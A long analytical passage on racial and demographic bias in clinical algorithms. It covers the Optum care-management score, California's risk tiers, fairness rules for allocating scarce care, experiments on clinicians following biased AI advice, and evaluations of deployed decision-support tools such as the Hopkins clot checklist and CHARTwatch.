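Doctors had a chance to repair the damage, because the hospital asked them about everyone above the 55th percentile and they could see how ill their patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

| How the programme chose patients | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
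|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest predicted patients among those with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Sickest predicted patients overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients by 8.6 percentage points over random choice. Actual enrolment raised it by 0.9 points, which Obermeyer and colleagues report was not significantly different from random choice (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients were also no sicker than randomly chosen patients with similar scores, so the doctors seem not to have given priority to the sickest patients of either race.

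This does not necessarily mean that doctors trusted the score too much. Automatically identified patients made up about 3% of the sample, but the programme took only 1.3%, so more than half of them cannot have enrolled. Enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic, insurance and living arrangements. Some doctors may have been too busy to respond, and others may have chosen the patients they thought would benefit most, who are not always the sickest. Nobody recorded whom the doctors would have chosen without the score. Whatever the reason, the doctors' involvement did little to correct the discrepancy.

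### Care-management programmes since 2019

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to build similar improvements into a later version.

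New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group in 2019, and the state's insurance regulator would investigate the algorithm, according to a news report listed in the AI Incident Database. Milliman, another seller of risk models, tested two of its own on Medicare patients and reported no indication of racial bias. The value of such a test depends on the outcome it uses, since Optum's algorithm also looked fair when judged by costs.

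*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a metric that could help developers choose a label before deploying a model. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed significantly between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions.

In Medi-Cal, California's public insurance programme for people with low incomes, the plans that manage patients' care have mostly used their own risk models, many of them proprietary. From January 1, 2027, they must instead use the state's risk tiers to prioritise outreach, according to *About RSST*, a page from California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS). Plans will get the tiers before most clinicians do, because DHCS has delayed care providers' access to the platform that carries them.

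According to DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026), the tiers are based on separate models for adults and children. The models predict harmful events such as emergency visits, social risks such as losing housing, and underuse of care that patients appear to need. Predicting underuse addresses the fault in Optum's algorithm, which treated patients who used little care as healthy. The state aimed to class no more than about 10% of members as high-risk. In testing, the high-risk tier included 23% of the adults who went on to have one of the predicted outcomes, and about 57% of the adults in the tier had one.

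DHCS also checked whether this sensitivity stayed within 20% of the state average for groups defined by race, language, sex and other characteristics. All but one group passed among adults, and all but one among children. With an average of 23%, sensitivity could be 18.4% in one group and 27.6% in another, so the model could flag patients in the second group 1.5 times as often as equally needy patients in the first and still pass. DHCS describes the check as a screening tool, not a definitive standard of fairness.

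Some label bias may remain because the models learn from insurance claims. If a woman with diabetes has never seen a doctor about it, her claims don't show that she is missing diabetes care. The effect of these changes on patients is also unclear. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* points to a lack of evidence on whether using models to allocate help narrows or widens existing disparities.

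### Equal shares, equal need or equal outcomes

Even with better labels, a hospital would still have to decide what a fair allocation is. Suppose it has 120 places on a programme and knows exactly who needs one: 100 of 1,000 patients in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. Without the programme, all 300 will be admitted to hospital. A place prevents admission for half of the patients in need in group A but only a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because group B's patients find it harder to attend appointments.

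| Rule | Places for A and B | Admissions prevented in A and B | Admissions remaining in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 60 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 70 and 185 |
| Equal chance for each patient in need | 40 and 80 | 20 and 20 | 80 and 180 |
| Smallest gap in outcomes | 0 and 120 | 0 and 30 | 100 and 170 |
| Most admissions prevented | 100 and 20 | 50 and 5 | 50 and 195 |

Each rule divides the places differently, even though the hospital makes no prediction errors. Equal allocation leaves group B's patients in need half as likely as group A's to get a place. Allocation by need leaves the original gap of 100 admissions unchanged, and preventing the most admissions widens it to 145. Rajkomar and colleagues' stronger version of equal outcomes requires both groups to benefit and the gap to narrow, so group B would have to get more than 80 of the places but not all of them. Equal allocation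 and allocation by need agree only if the groups have the same level of need.

Equal allocation looks most attractive when the labels reflect past under-treatment, as in Rajkomar and colleagues' example of cardiac catheterisation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 white men with chest pain need the procedure, as do 100 of 1,000 African American women, and that doctors in the past referred 90 of those men but only 60 of those women. A model that reproduces these referrals would match the records perfectly, but it would miss 40 of the women who need the procedure and only 10 of the men.

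The hospital could lower the threshold for women until the model flags 90 of them as well. The result depends on which 30 women this adds. If the model ranks the overlooked women just below the women doctors used to refer, all 30 need the procedure. If it can't distinguish the overlooked women from the other women, only about one of the 30 does, and the rest are false alarms. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that clinicians who are biased against recommending the procedure for women may dismiss the new alerts. If doctors acted on two thirds of the flags and found no other patients, 60 women would get the procedure, as before, even if all 90 flags were correct.

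Coots and colleagues argue that equal allocation can harm every group when risk differs between groups. In their lung-cancer example, the 2% risk threshold is where the expected benefit of a scan equals its downsides, including false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. To screen every group at 62%, the rate for White people, a hospital would have to lower the threshold to about 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. Many of the additional Asian and Hispanic patients could expect more harm than good from a scan. Black patients with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would lose a worthwhile scan, although Black men have the highest lung-cancer mortality of any group of men in the United States.

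Equalising the share of cancers missed causes a similar problem. Among patients with lung cancer, the model misses 44% of Hispanic patients and 10% of Black patients at the 2% threshold. Bringing every group to about 15% would again mean scanning low-risk Hispanic and Asian people and withholding scans from some Black and White people who would benefit.

The care-management data support this case against equal allocation. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients the algorithm automatically identified, so a rule of equal shares would have given them fewer places. Rajkomar and colleagues allow the shares to be adjusted for differences in illness. That adjustment would have revealed the problem, but it brings the rule close to allocation by need.

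The argument about screening depends on the risk estimates being accurate for each group. If they come from records that understate one group's disease, a single threshold will miss members of that group who would benefit from screening. Coots and colleagues accept this and treat the care-management algorithm as a true case of label bias.

Scarcity also affects whether an accurate, unbiased model is enough. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) distinguish decisions in which patient and doctor both want an accurate prediction from those in which every patient wants a high score. Deciding whether to take a statin is the first kind, and an accurate, unbiased model is enough. Choosing patients for a care programme with limited places is the second kind. Giving one patient a place means refusing another, so somebody has to decide whose claim comes first.

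Coots and colleagues would judge an algorithm by its consequences for patients rather than by its rates of flags or errors. In their diabetes screening example, a model that ignored race gave inaccurate risks for every racial group. Yet including race would leave the recommendation unchanged for 94% of people and raise the overall benefit by only 0.2%, because most people whose recommendation would change were near the threshold and had little to gain or lose. When resources are scarce, people using this approach must still decide how much total benefit to give up for a smaller gap between groups, as the last two rows of the hospital example show.

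The same score can serve both kinds of decision. Doctors use estimates of kidney function to choose drug doses and to decide who needs a transplant. Older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test results, which made Black patients look less in need of a transplant. Many hospitals responded by applying the equation for non-Black patients to everyone. Coots and colleagues point out that this usually underestimated Black patients' kidney function, which could help them get a transplant but also lead to wrong diagnoses and overtreatment. A later equation replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, and is about equally accurate for Black and other patients.

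## Experiments on advice that is worse for some patients

Clinicians partly determine how much of a model's unfairness reaches patients. They may correct a difference between groups by ignoring the model where it is weak, pass it on by following the model everywhere, or enlarge it by using good advice more for some patients than for others. In the earlier yes/no example, a clinician who relied on the AI as much as the CORA physicians did would pass on 8.5 points of its 20-point gap in accuracy between the groups. This assumes that she relies on the AI equally in both groups, and testing whether clinicians do so requires an experiment.

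This section covers four experiments published between 2022 and 2025. Participants judged written cases, photographs or videos, so no real patient depended on their answers. All four experiments used AI systems that are old by late-2026 standards.

### A model that misjudges older and heavier patients

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Two vignettes came without AI, six came with a model's score from 0 to 100 for each cause, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

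In three of the six AI vignettes, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, trials.co's copy of the registry entry, describes three versions of the bias. One version always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity. Another did the same for pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The third rated COPD as highly likely whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray, so it depended on the image rather than the patient. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses were normal.

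Half the clinicians also saw an explanation whenever a score was above 50. It was a heatmap over the X-ray that marked the regions with the most influence on the score. AuntMinnieEurope gives the share of diagnostic judgements that were correct:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians without AI were right 73% of the time, and the biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heatmaps the drop was about two points smaller, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in accuracy between good and bad advice also changed little, at 14.2 points without heatmaps and 13.5 with them.

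Heatmaps for the biased model pointed to plainly irrelevant places. Co-author Michael Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* that the heart failure map highlighted body fat. The pneumonia map highlighted features of age such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Two thirds of the participants did not know that an AI could be biased by patient demographics. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers also suggested clinicians may need practice with such explanations and that text might work better than images. The biases were also medically plausible. Heart failure is more common in obese people and pneumonia in the very old, so a high score would not have looked strange. Three vignettes gave participants few chances to spot a pattern.

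Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. The average may understate how strongly the biased scores misled them, because the registry entry defines accuracy over all three diagnoses and only one had a biased score. If the published figures follow that definition, and the biased score affected only its own diagnosis, accuracy on that diagnosis fell by about 34 points.

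Reports give different numbers of participants. The registry entry records 457, which matches the total of MDedge's two groups (226 with explanations and 231 without). Axios rounds this to "about 450". AuntMinnieEurope gives 572 without explaining the difference. The larger figure may include people who agreed to take part but did not complete a vignette. The figure to use is 457, because that is how many clinicians the researchers randomised.

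The experiment compared a good model with a bad one. It did not test whether clinicians treat old and young patients differently when one model advises on both. The 14-point gap is therefore an estimate of what would happen at a hospital whose model worked normally for most patients but failed completely for one group. Few real models fail that badly. A model that was slightly less accurate for patients over 80 would do less harm, but clinicians would find the difference even harder to notice.

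### An order and a flag

Jabbour's biased model gave clinicians a score, while *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the wording of biased advice matters. (This is Hammaad Adam, not the Adam who led the simulations of feedback loops.) Between May and December 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same summary described a white man to some participants and an African-American man to others.

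The advice came from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Adam and colleagues trained it further on about 2,000 short sentences, enough to make it recommend the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. They also made an unbiased version. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence if the model recommended the police, and no flag if it recommended medical help. A baseline group received no AI advice.

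The table gives the clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio above 1 means that they called the police more often for that group:

| | African-American men, compared with white men | Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Unbiased order | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased order | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

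Only the two ratios for biased orders differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would mean police calls for about 40% of African-American men. These clinicians had shown no bias without the AI, so they were not simply using its advice as an excuse to do what they already wanted.

A biased order to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so (odds ratio 2.82), while a biased flag for risk of violence had no detectable effect (0.87). The two meant almost the same thing, because the instructions gave risk of violence as the only reason to call the police. But a clinician can follow an order without going back to the patient's summary, and must still decide whether the summary supports a flag. Adam and colleagues think a flag therefore leaves room for clinicians to use their own judgement. They did not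 measure how closely anyone reread the summaries, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Another difference between the two formats was that participants who got orders received explicit advice on every call, whereas those who got flags received none when the model favoured medical help. This may explain some of the extra influence of orders.

The flag's effect on bias is less certain than it appears in the table. Judging by the published confidence intervals, chance could easily explain the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 for race, but is less likely to explain the difference for religion. Chance is less likely overall because the non-experts showed the same pattern, with ratios of 1.55 and 1.72 for biased orders and 1.02 and 0.83 for biased flags.

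A flag that people can ignore is also less useful when it is right. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's orders (2.74) more than its flags (1.57), and non-experts showed no significant response to its flags. Clinicians seemed to follow the unbiased flags and disregard the biased ones, which would be ideal, but the evidence for that difference is borderline. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found its flags unreasonable. If so, clinicians might still follow flags from a model with a subtler bias.

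The summaries stated race outright and indicated religion through details, such as the man avoiding alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. Participants may have guessed the study's purpose and been on their guard, so the baseline may not have revealed all their biases. The study also had no right answers, so it shows that biased orders made decisions depend on race and religion, but not how many of those decisions were wrong.

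### A fair model and an unequal team

Both of those models were unfair by design. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) used a model that was about equally accurate for everyone, but the gap still widened.

Researchers recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries and showed them photographs from a set of 364 images covering 46 skin diseases. A physician typed up to three diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion if it differed from them. The physician could ignore the suggestion, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis. The AI was a VGG-16 network, a design from 2014, which the researchers had trained further on 31,219 skin images. On the eight diseases that made up most of the set, it was right for 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin.

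Without the AI, dermatologists and generalists both did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Across all participants, the leading diagnosis was right four percentage points less often on dark skin. With the AI, the accuracy of leading diagnoses on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for generalists. But the generalists' gap between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points, while the dermatologists' gap did not widen significantly.

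The table shows how a generalist could get unequal results for two groups of patients from equally accurate advice. I assumed that the AI is right for 57% of images in each group and that its errors are independent of hers. I chose the rates at which she adopts correct suggestions to bring the totals close to the published ones.

| Per 100 images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist right at first | 14 | 11 |
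| Generalist wrong, AI right | 49 | 51 |
| Of those, correct suggestion made the leading diagnosis | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Right at the end | 25 | 17 |

The gap grows from three points to eight, although the AI offers slightly more useful corrections for dark skin. If the generalist had accepted 22% of the correct suggestions for dark skin too, she would have been right on about 22 images and the gap would have stayed at three points.

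Groh and colleagues offer a possible reason. The AI prompts doctors to consider diseases they had not thought of, and a generalist may not know what she can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, typically looks like a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can be brown, black or purple on darker skin. A generalist who knows only the red version may see the correct suggestion and reject it. In line with this account, generalists who reported seeing mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light when working alone, while dermatologists showed no significant difference by the patients they usually saw. But nobody tested the explanation directly, for instance by training some generalists on dark skin first.

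Patients with dark skin were better off with the AI than without it, but the gap widened because they gained less, perhaps six points compared with eleven for patients with light skin. Doctors giving up correct diagnoses for wrong advice, the failure that most automation-bias experiments look for, was not the main cause. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases, too few to produce a five-point change.

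It is uncertain whether the AI changed the gap differently for specialists and generalists. The difference between the two groups was four points for the leading diagnosis, which was not significant (P = 0.23), and eight points when any diagnosis on the list counted, which was significant (P = 0.03). The task was also much harder than clinical work, because doctors had one photograph and no history, and could not touch the skin or question the patient.

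The position of one button on the screen affected accuracy more than skin tone did. Clinicians used the button to make the suggestion their leading diagnosis, and moving it from the top of the list to the bottom lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 12 points among dermatologists and 7 among generalists. The order of the buttons did not significantly alter the effect of skin tone.

### One chest-pain case

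Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found no widening of the gap between patient groups. They showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest symptoms after a walk. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after getting advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. For the first two questions, they all read the same text, which GPT-4 had written in April 2023. For the other two, they asked GPT-4 their own questions.

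| Average score | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Gain | 18 points | 18 points | |

Physicians did better with the Black woman from the start, although the researchers had expected the opposite based on an earlier study with the same videos. The researchers suggest that physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching them. The advice raised both scores equally, so the difference remained.

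A single scripted case can show that physicians will change their minds on GPT-4's advice, and that they can do so equally for two patients. It also holds the medical facts constant, which no field study can do. Much of the improvement came from the first question, which asked where to send the patient. Only 12% chose the emergency department before they saw the advice.

The trial cannot show that AI advice is harmless to Black women in general. The videos changed race and sex together, so opposite effects of the two could cancel out. The prepared advice was the same for both patients, and the researchers found that GPT-4 made similar suggestions whatever race or sex they stated. The trial therefore tested how evenly physicians follow the same advice for different patients, not how they respond when the advice itself differs. The result also applies to only one version of the model. When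 the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within days instead of a visit to the emergency department.

The trial was also small, with 25 physicians for each patient. If physicians' gains had a standard deviation of three quarters of a question, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains would extend about 10 percentage points either way. A widening of five points, the size that Groh and colleagues found, could therefore have gone undetected. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would have needed about 220 physicians for each patient.

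### Language-model advice that changes with the patient's background

GPT-4's advice on chest pain did not depend on who the patient was, but in another study, language models' advice varied with the patient's background. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature Medicine*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds and identical clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients.

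The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, reports that they recommended mental-health assessments six or seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. An unnecessary invasive procedure is a harm, and a psychiatric assessment may distract from the physical complaint that brought the patient in. Counting how often each group receives extra care could make these harms look like an advantage.

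The direction and size of such differences vary with the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race together in emergency triage, which can reveal a bias, such as one against Black women, that separate averages by sex and by race would hide.

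The models in Omar's study included GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the systems that hospitals can buy now. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. With 1.7 million outputs, even very small differences can be statistically significant, and Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions "occasionally".

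No clinician received the advice in Omar's study, so its effect on care would depend on how doctors used it. As with flags for a care programme, only part of a gap in recommendations becomes a gap in care. If doctors order a scan for 80% of patients when the model recommends one and 40% when it doesn't, a 10-point gap in recommendations between high-income and low-income patients becomes a four-point gap in scans.

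Doctors would have little chance of noticing this bias. Omar and colleagues could see it because they ran each case 32 times with different labels. A doctor sees one patient and one recommendation, and either scanning or waiting is reasonable for many patients. Each decision could withstand review even though the pattern across patients was unfair. A doctor who followed such advice may not have shown automation bias, because none of the evidence available to her contradicted it.

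Among the four experiments, Adam and colleagues built a bias into the language-model advice they gave clinicians, while Goh and colleagues used advice with no apparent bias. A natural next step would be to show clinicians a current model's unaltered advice on the same case, with the patient's background varied at random.

### When the gap grows

Putting the results side by side shows two ways in which advice can produce or widen a gap:

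| | Was the advice equally good or neutral for each group? | Did clinicians use it? | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour, biased model | No | Yes | About 14 points between patients with good and bad advice |
| Adam, biased order | No | Yes | Created a gap by race and religion |
| Adam, biased flag | No | Hardly | None detected |
| Groh, generalists | Yes | Apparently less for dark skin | Widened by five points |
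| Groh, dermatologists | Yes | Yes | No significant change |
| Goh | Yes | Yes, to a similar degree | No change |

When the advice was worse for some patients, the damage depended on how closely clinicians followed it. Clinicians' own fairness did not protect patients. The clinicians in Adam's study were unbiased until they received prescriptive advice from the model, and the physicians in Vinas's experiments had no reason to treat the two invented patient groups differently. Advice that was equally good for all patients did damage if clinicians could not judge it equally well for each of them.

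Jabbour's clinicians would have done better to distrust the biased scores, whereas Groh's generalists should have trusted the AI more, especially on dark skin. If the generalists had always made its suggestion their leading diagnosis, they would have been right for 58% of the dark-skin images of the eight main diseases and 56% of the light-skin ones. That is far above their own accuracy, with almost no gap between skin tones. The network had an advantage, because it chose among nine labels while the doctors did not know which diseases to expect. A general warning that AI can be biased against dark skin could make such generalists reject even more correct suggestions.

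A hospital that tests a model without clinicians would catch the faults in Jabbour's and Adam's models but would pass Groh's. To find the problem with using Groh's model, the hospital would have to compare clinicians' accuracy with and without it in each group of patients.

None of the four experiments found that advice significantly narrowed an existing gap between patient groups. A strong model could do so if clinicians followed it consistently, because their decisions would then be about as equal across groups as the model's. Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 50% of patients in each of two groups, and a model is right for 80% in the first and 75% in the second. If she follows the model in a random 90% of cases in both groups, she is right for 77% and 72.5%. If she follows it in only 60% of cases in the second group, her accuracy there drops to 65% and the gap grows from 4.5 points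 to 12. Her uneven use of the model would account for 7.5 of those 12 points.

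## What deployed systems have done to differences in care

Vignettes can show how clinicians respond to unequal advice, but finding out whether a system has changed who gets care requires records of real patients, which few studies have. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a 2023 review for the US government research agency AHRQ, included 58 studies. Only seven used an algorithm to manage patients or reported what happened to real patients. The rest estimated the effects by simulation. A later version, summarised in HCN's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare*, covers 63 studies, including 51 modelling exercises and one randomised trial.

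Seventeen of AHRQ's studies examined whether algorithms change racial and ethnic disparities. Eleven found that algorithms may preserve or worsen disparities, five found that they may reduce them, and one found no effect. These results are a poor guide to the typical system because most of the 17 studies were simulations and researchers may prefer to study algorithms they already suspect.

A system can narrow a gap in care by finding patients whom clinicians overlook, or by setting the same response whenever certain facts are present, so that care depends less on a particular doctor's assumptions. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need a treatment. Clinicians recognise 80 in group A and treat 90% of those, but recognise only 60 in group B and treat 70% of those.

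| | Treated in A | Treated in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 72 | 42 | 30 |
| A model finds half of the overlooked patients | 81 | 56 | 25 |
| A fixed response raises treatment of recognised patients to 90% in both groups | 72 | 54 | 18 |
| Both | 81 | 72 | 9 |

The first route needs an accurate model, but a checklist may be enough for the second.

### A mandatory checklist for clot prevention

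Patients in hospital are prone to blood clots in the veins, which can travel to the lungs and kill. Johns Hopkins made its doctors complete a computerised checklist of each patient's risk factors and reasons to avoid blood thinners. The tool then recommended a preventive treatment. It used fixed rules, and doctors could not skip the checklist, though they evidently could depart from the recommendation. Lau, Haider and colleagues, in *Eliminating healthcare disparities via mandatory clinical decision support* (2015), compared prescribing before and after for 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 medical patients:

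| Patients prescribed the right prevention (Black and White patients, in the order the abstract names them) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 70.1% and 56.6% | 84.5% and 85.5% |
| Medicine | 69.5% and 61.7% | 91.8% and 88.0% |

If the figures are read in that order, Black patients were treated better beforehand, so it is not clear that the software helped a group that doctors had neglected.

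Lau and colleagues conclude that the tool eliminated the racial disparities. Their results support this better for trauma patients than for medical patients, who still had a gap, though it shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 3.8 and was no longer statistically significant. Judging by the published P values, chance could easily produce a narrowing of that size. In relative terms, the gap in missed prevention among medical patients widened. The worse-treated group was 1.26 times as likely as the other group to go without the right prevention before the checklist (38.3% against 30.5%) and 1.46 times as likely afterwards (12.0% against 8.2%).

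The study had no comparison hospital, so other improvements could have contributed. Still, prescribing improved by 14 to 29 points in every group, which is a lot to attribute to gradual change. Doctors had been assessing only some patients before the checklist made them assess everyone. There was no need to select patients, because everyone in hospital should have this assessment.

### From the prescription to the dose

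The Hopkins researchers then found that patients often did not receive prescribed doses. Patients missed doses mainly because they refused them, and the rate of missed doses also differed by race. *Using electronic health record system triggers to target delivery* (Owodunni, Haut and colleagues, 2020) tested a fixed-rule alert for this problem. Whenever a patient on one of four wards missed a dose, the system paged a health educator, who went to the ward and found out why. Patients who had refused could talk with the educator, read a handout available in eight languages or watch a video. Twelve other wards continued their usual care.

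| Estimated share of doses missed | Educator wards, before | Educator wards, after | Other wards, before | Other wards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 7.4% | 4.9% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| White patients | 10.6% | 6.2% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| Patients of other races | 8.8% | 4.9% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

Compared with the other wards, the odds of a missed dose fell by 39% for Black patients (95% CI 19% to 54%), 43% for White patients (25% to 56%) and 50% for all other patients (12% to 71%). These intervals overlap widely, so the programme may have worked equally well for everyone. The gap in missed doses between Black and White patients still fell from 3.2 points to 1.3, because a similar relative improvement prevents more missed doses in the group that misses more.

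The comparison wards make this a stronger design than a simple before-and-after study, but the researchers chose the four wards for convenience, and those wards already missed fewer doses.

Owodunni and colleagues also recorded which patients got a response to the alert, which studies rarely do. The educator was not always in the hospital and reached only 272 of 726 eligible patients. On medical wards she reached White and non-White patients about equally often (48% and 47%), but on surgical wards she reached a smaller share of White patients (18%) than of non-White patients (30%). Even when a protocol sets the same response for every alert, that response can reach groups unequally.

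### Aspirin in pregnancy and amputation in diabetes

Low-dose aspirin helps prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, but doctors recommend it too rarely, particularly to Black patients. *Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation* (Melissa Wong, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision-support tool in the electronic health record at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The tool was probably a fixed rule, since guidelines list who should take aspirin. Doctors could still decide for themselves.

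The result in the title is striking, but the design is weak. The researchers compared the winter of 2019–20 with the winter of 2023–24, and much besides the software can change at a hospital in four years. They counted aspirin as recommended if the doctor had ordered it or documented a discussion of it, so a prompt may have improved the notes more than it changed what doctors told patients.

Ganju and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Decision Support Systems in Attenuating Racial Biases*, studied amputations among Black and White patients at hospitals in California, Florida and Maryland. Diabetes can block the arteries of the leg, and a patient may lose a foot that an operation to restore blood flow could have saved. The decision support consisted of set protocols and checklists, according to Tradeoffs, a health-policy news organisation.

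Their method compares changes over time at hospitals that adopt decision support with changes at hospitals that don't. Suppose the racial gap in amputations falls from 4 per 1,000 patients to 2 at the adopting hospitals, and from 4 to 3.5 at the others. The estimated effect of the software is then a reduction of 1.5 per 1,000. This estimate is valid only if the gap would have changed by the same amount at both sets of hospitals without the software. If the adopting hospitals also opened foot clinics that year, the estimate includes the clinics' effect on the gap.

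Adoption significantly reduced the gap in amputation rates, and Ganju and colleagues found no evidence that it only postponed the operations. The reason for the reduction is less clear. In George Mason University's *Information technology can help stem racial bias* (2020), co-author Brad Greenwood suggests that the prompts make physicians ask for objective facts where they might otherwise make assumptions about a patient. But the paper attributes the effect to protocols that match patients with the right specialists, not to changes in individual physicians' decisions. Both explanations could be partly true if the facts a checklist collects determine who gets referred. A referral could then prevent an amputation even if the first doctor's assumptions stayed the same.

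### CHARTwatch in Toronto

CHARTwatch, the early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital, uses machine learning, and its response pathway allows for clinical judgement. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* describes an evaluation by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues, who compared patients treated before deployment with patients treated between late 2020 and mid-2022. They ran the model on the earlier patients' records to compare high-risk patients in both periods, and weighted the data to make the two groups more alike.

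After deployment, staff measured vital signs more often in every group and prescribed more antibiotics. They also prescribed more steroids to several groups, including patients from richer neighbourhoods and patients from neighbourhoods with fewer racialised or newcomer residents. This could be the start of a new gap, but a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another do not prove that the two rises differ.

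The in-hospital death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. No single group's rate changed significantly, but detecting a fall of that size in one group would take about 11,400 admissions in each period, many more than the hospital had among homeless patients.

The researchers excluded admissions for COVID-19 and influenza, but the pandemic changed hospitals in other ways that weighting can't remove. They also lacked reliable data on race and language, so they used neighbourhood averages, which can hide differences between patients in the same neighbourhood.

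The first route is still possible even though the model's sensitivity is similar across groups, because an equally sensitive model helps most in groups where clinicians had been overlooking the most patients.

### The rise in code-status orders

The largest change was in the share of homeless patients given a new code-status order, which rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. These orders record what staff should do if a patient's heart or breathing stops, such as whether to attempt resuscitation. The share did not change significantly among other patients. The percentages for homeless patients could come from very few people, since 1 in 37 is 2.7% and 11 in 40 is 27.5%.

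On the favourable reading, the pathway corrected an omission. It prompts staff to discuss the goals of care with high-risk patients, and they had seldom recorded such a discussion with homeless patients. Without an order, staff have no record of whether a patient wants full treatment, and may use a ventilator on someone who would have refused it. The new orders may include many requests for full treatment.

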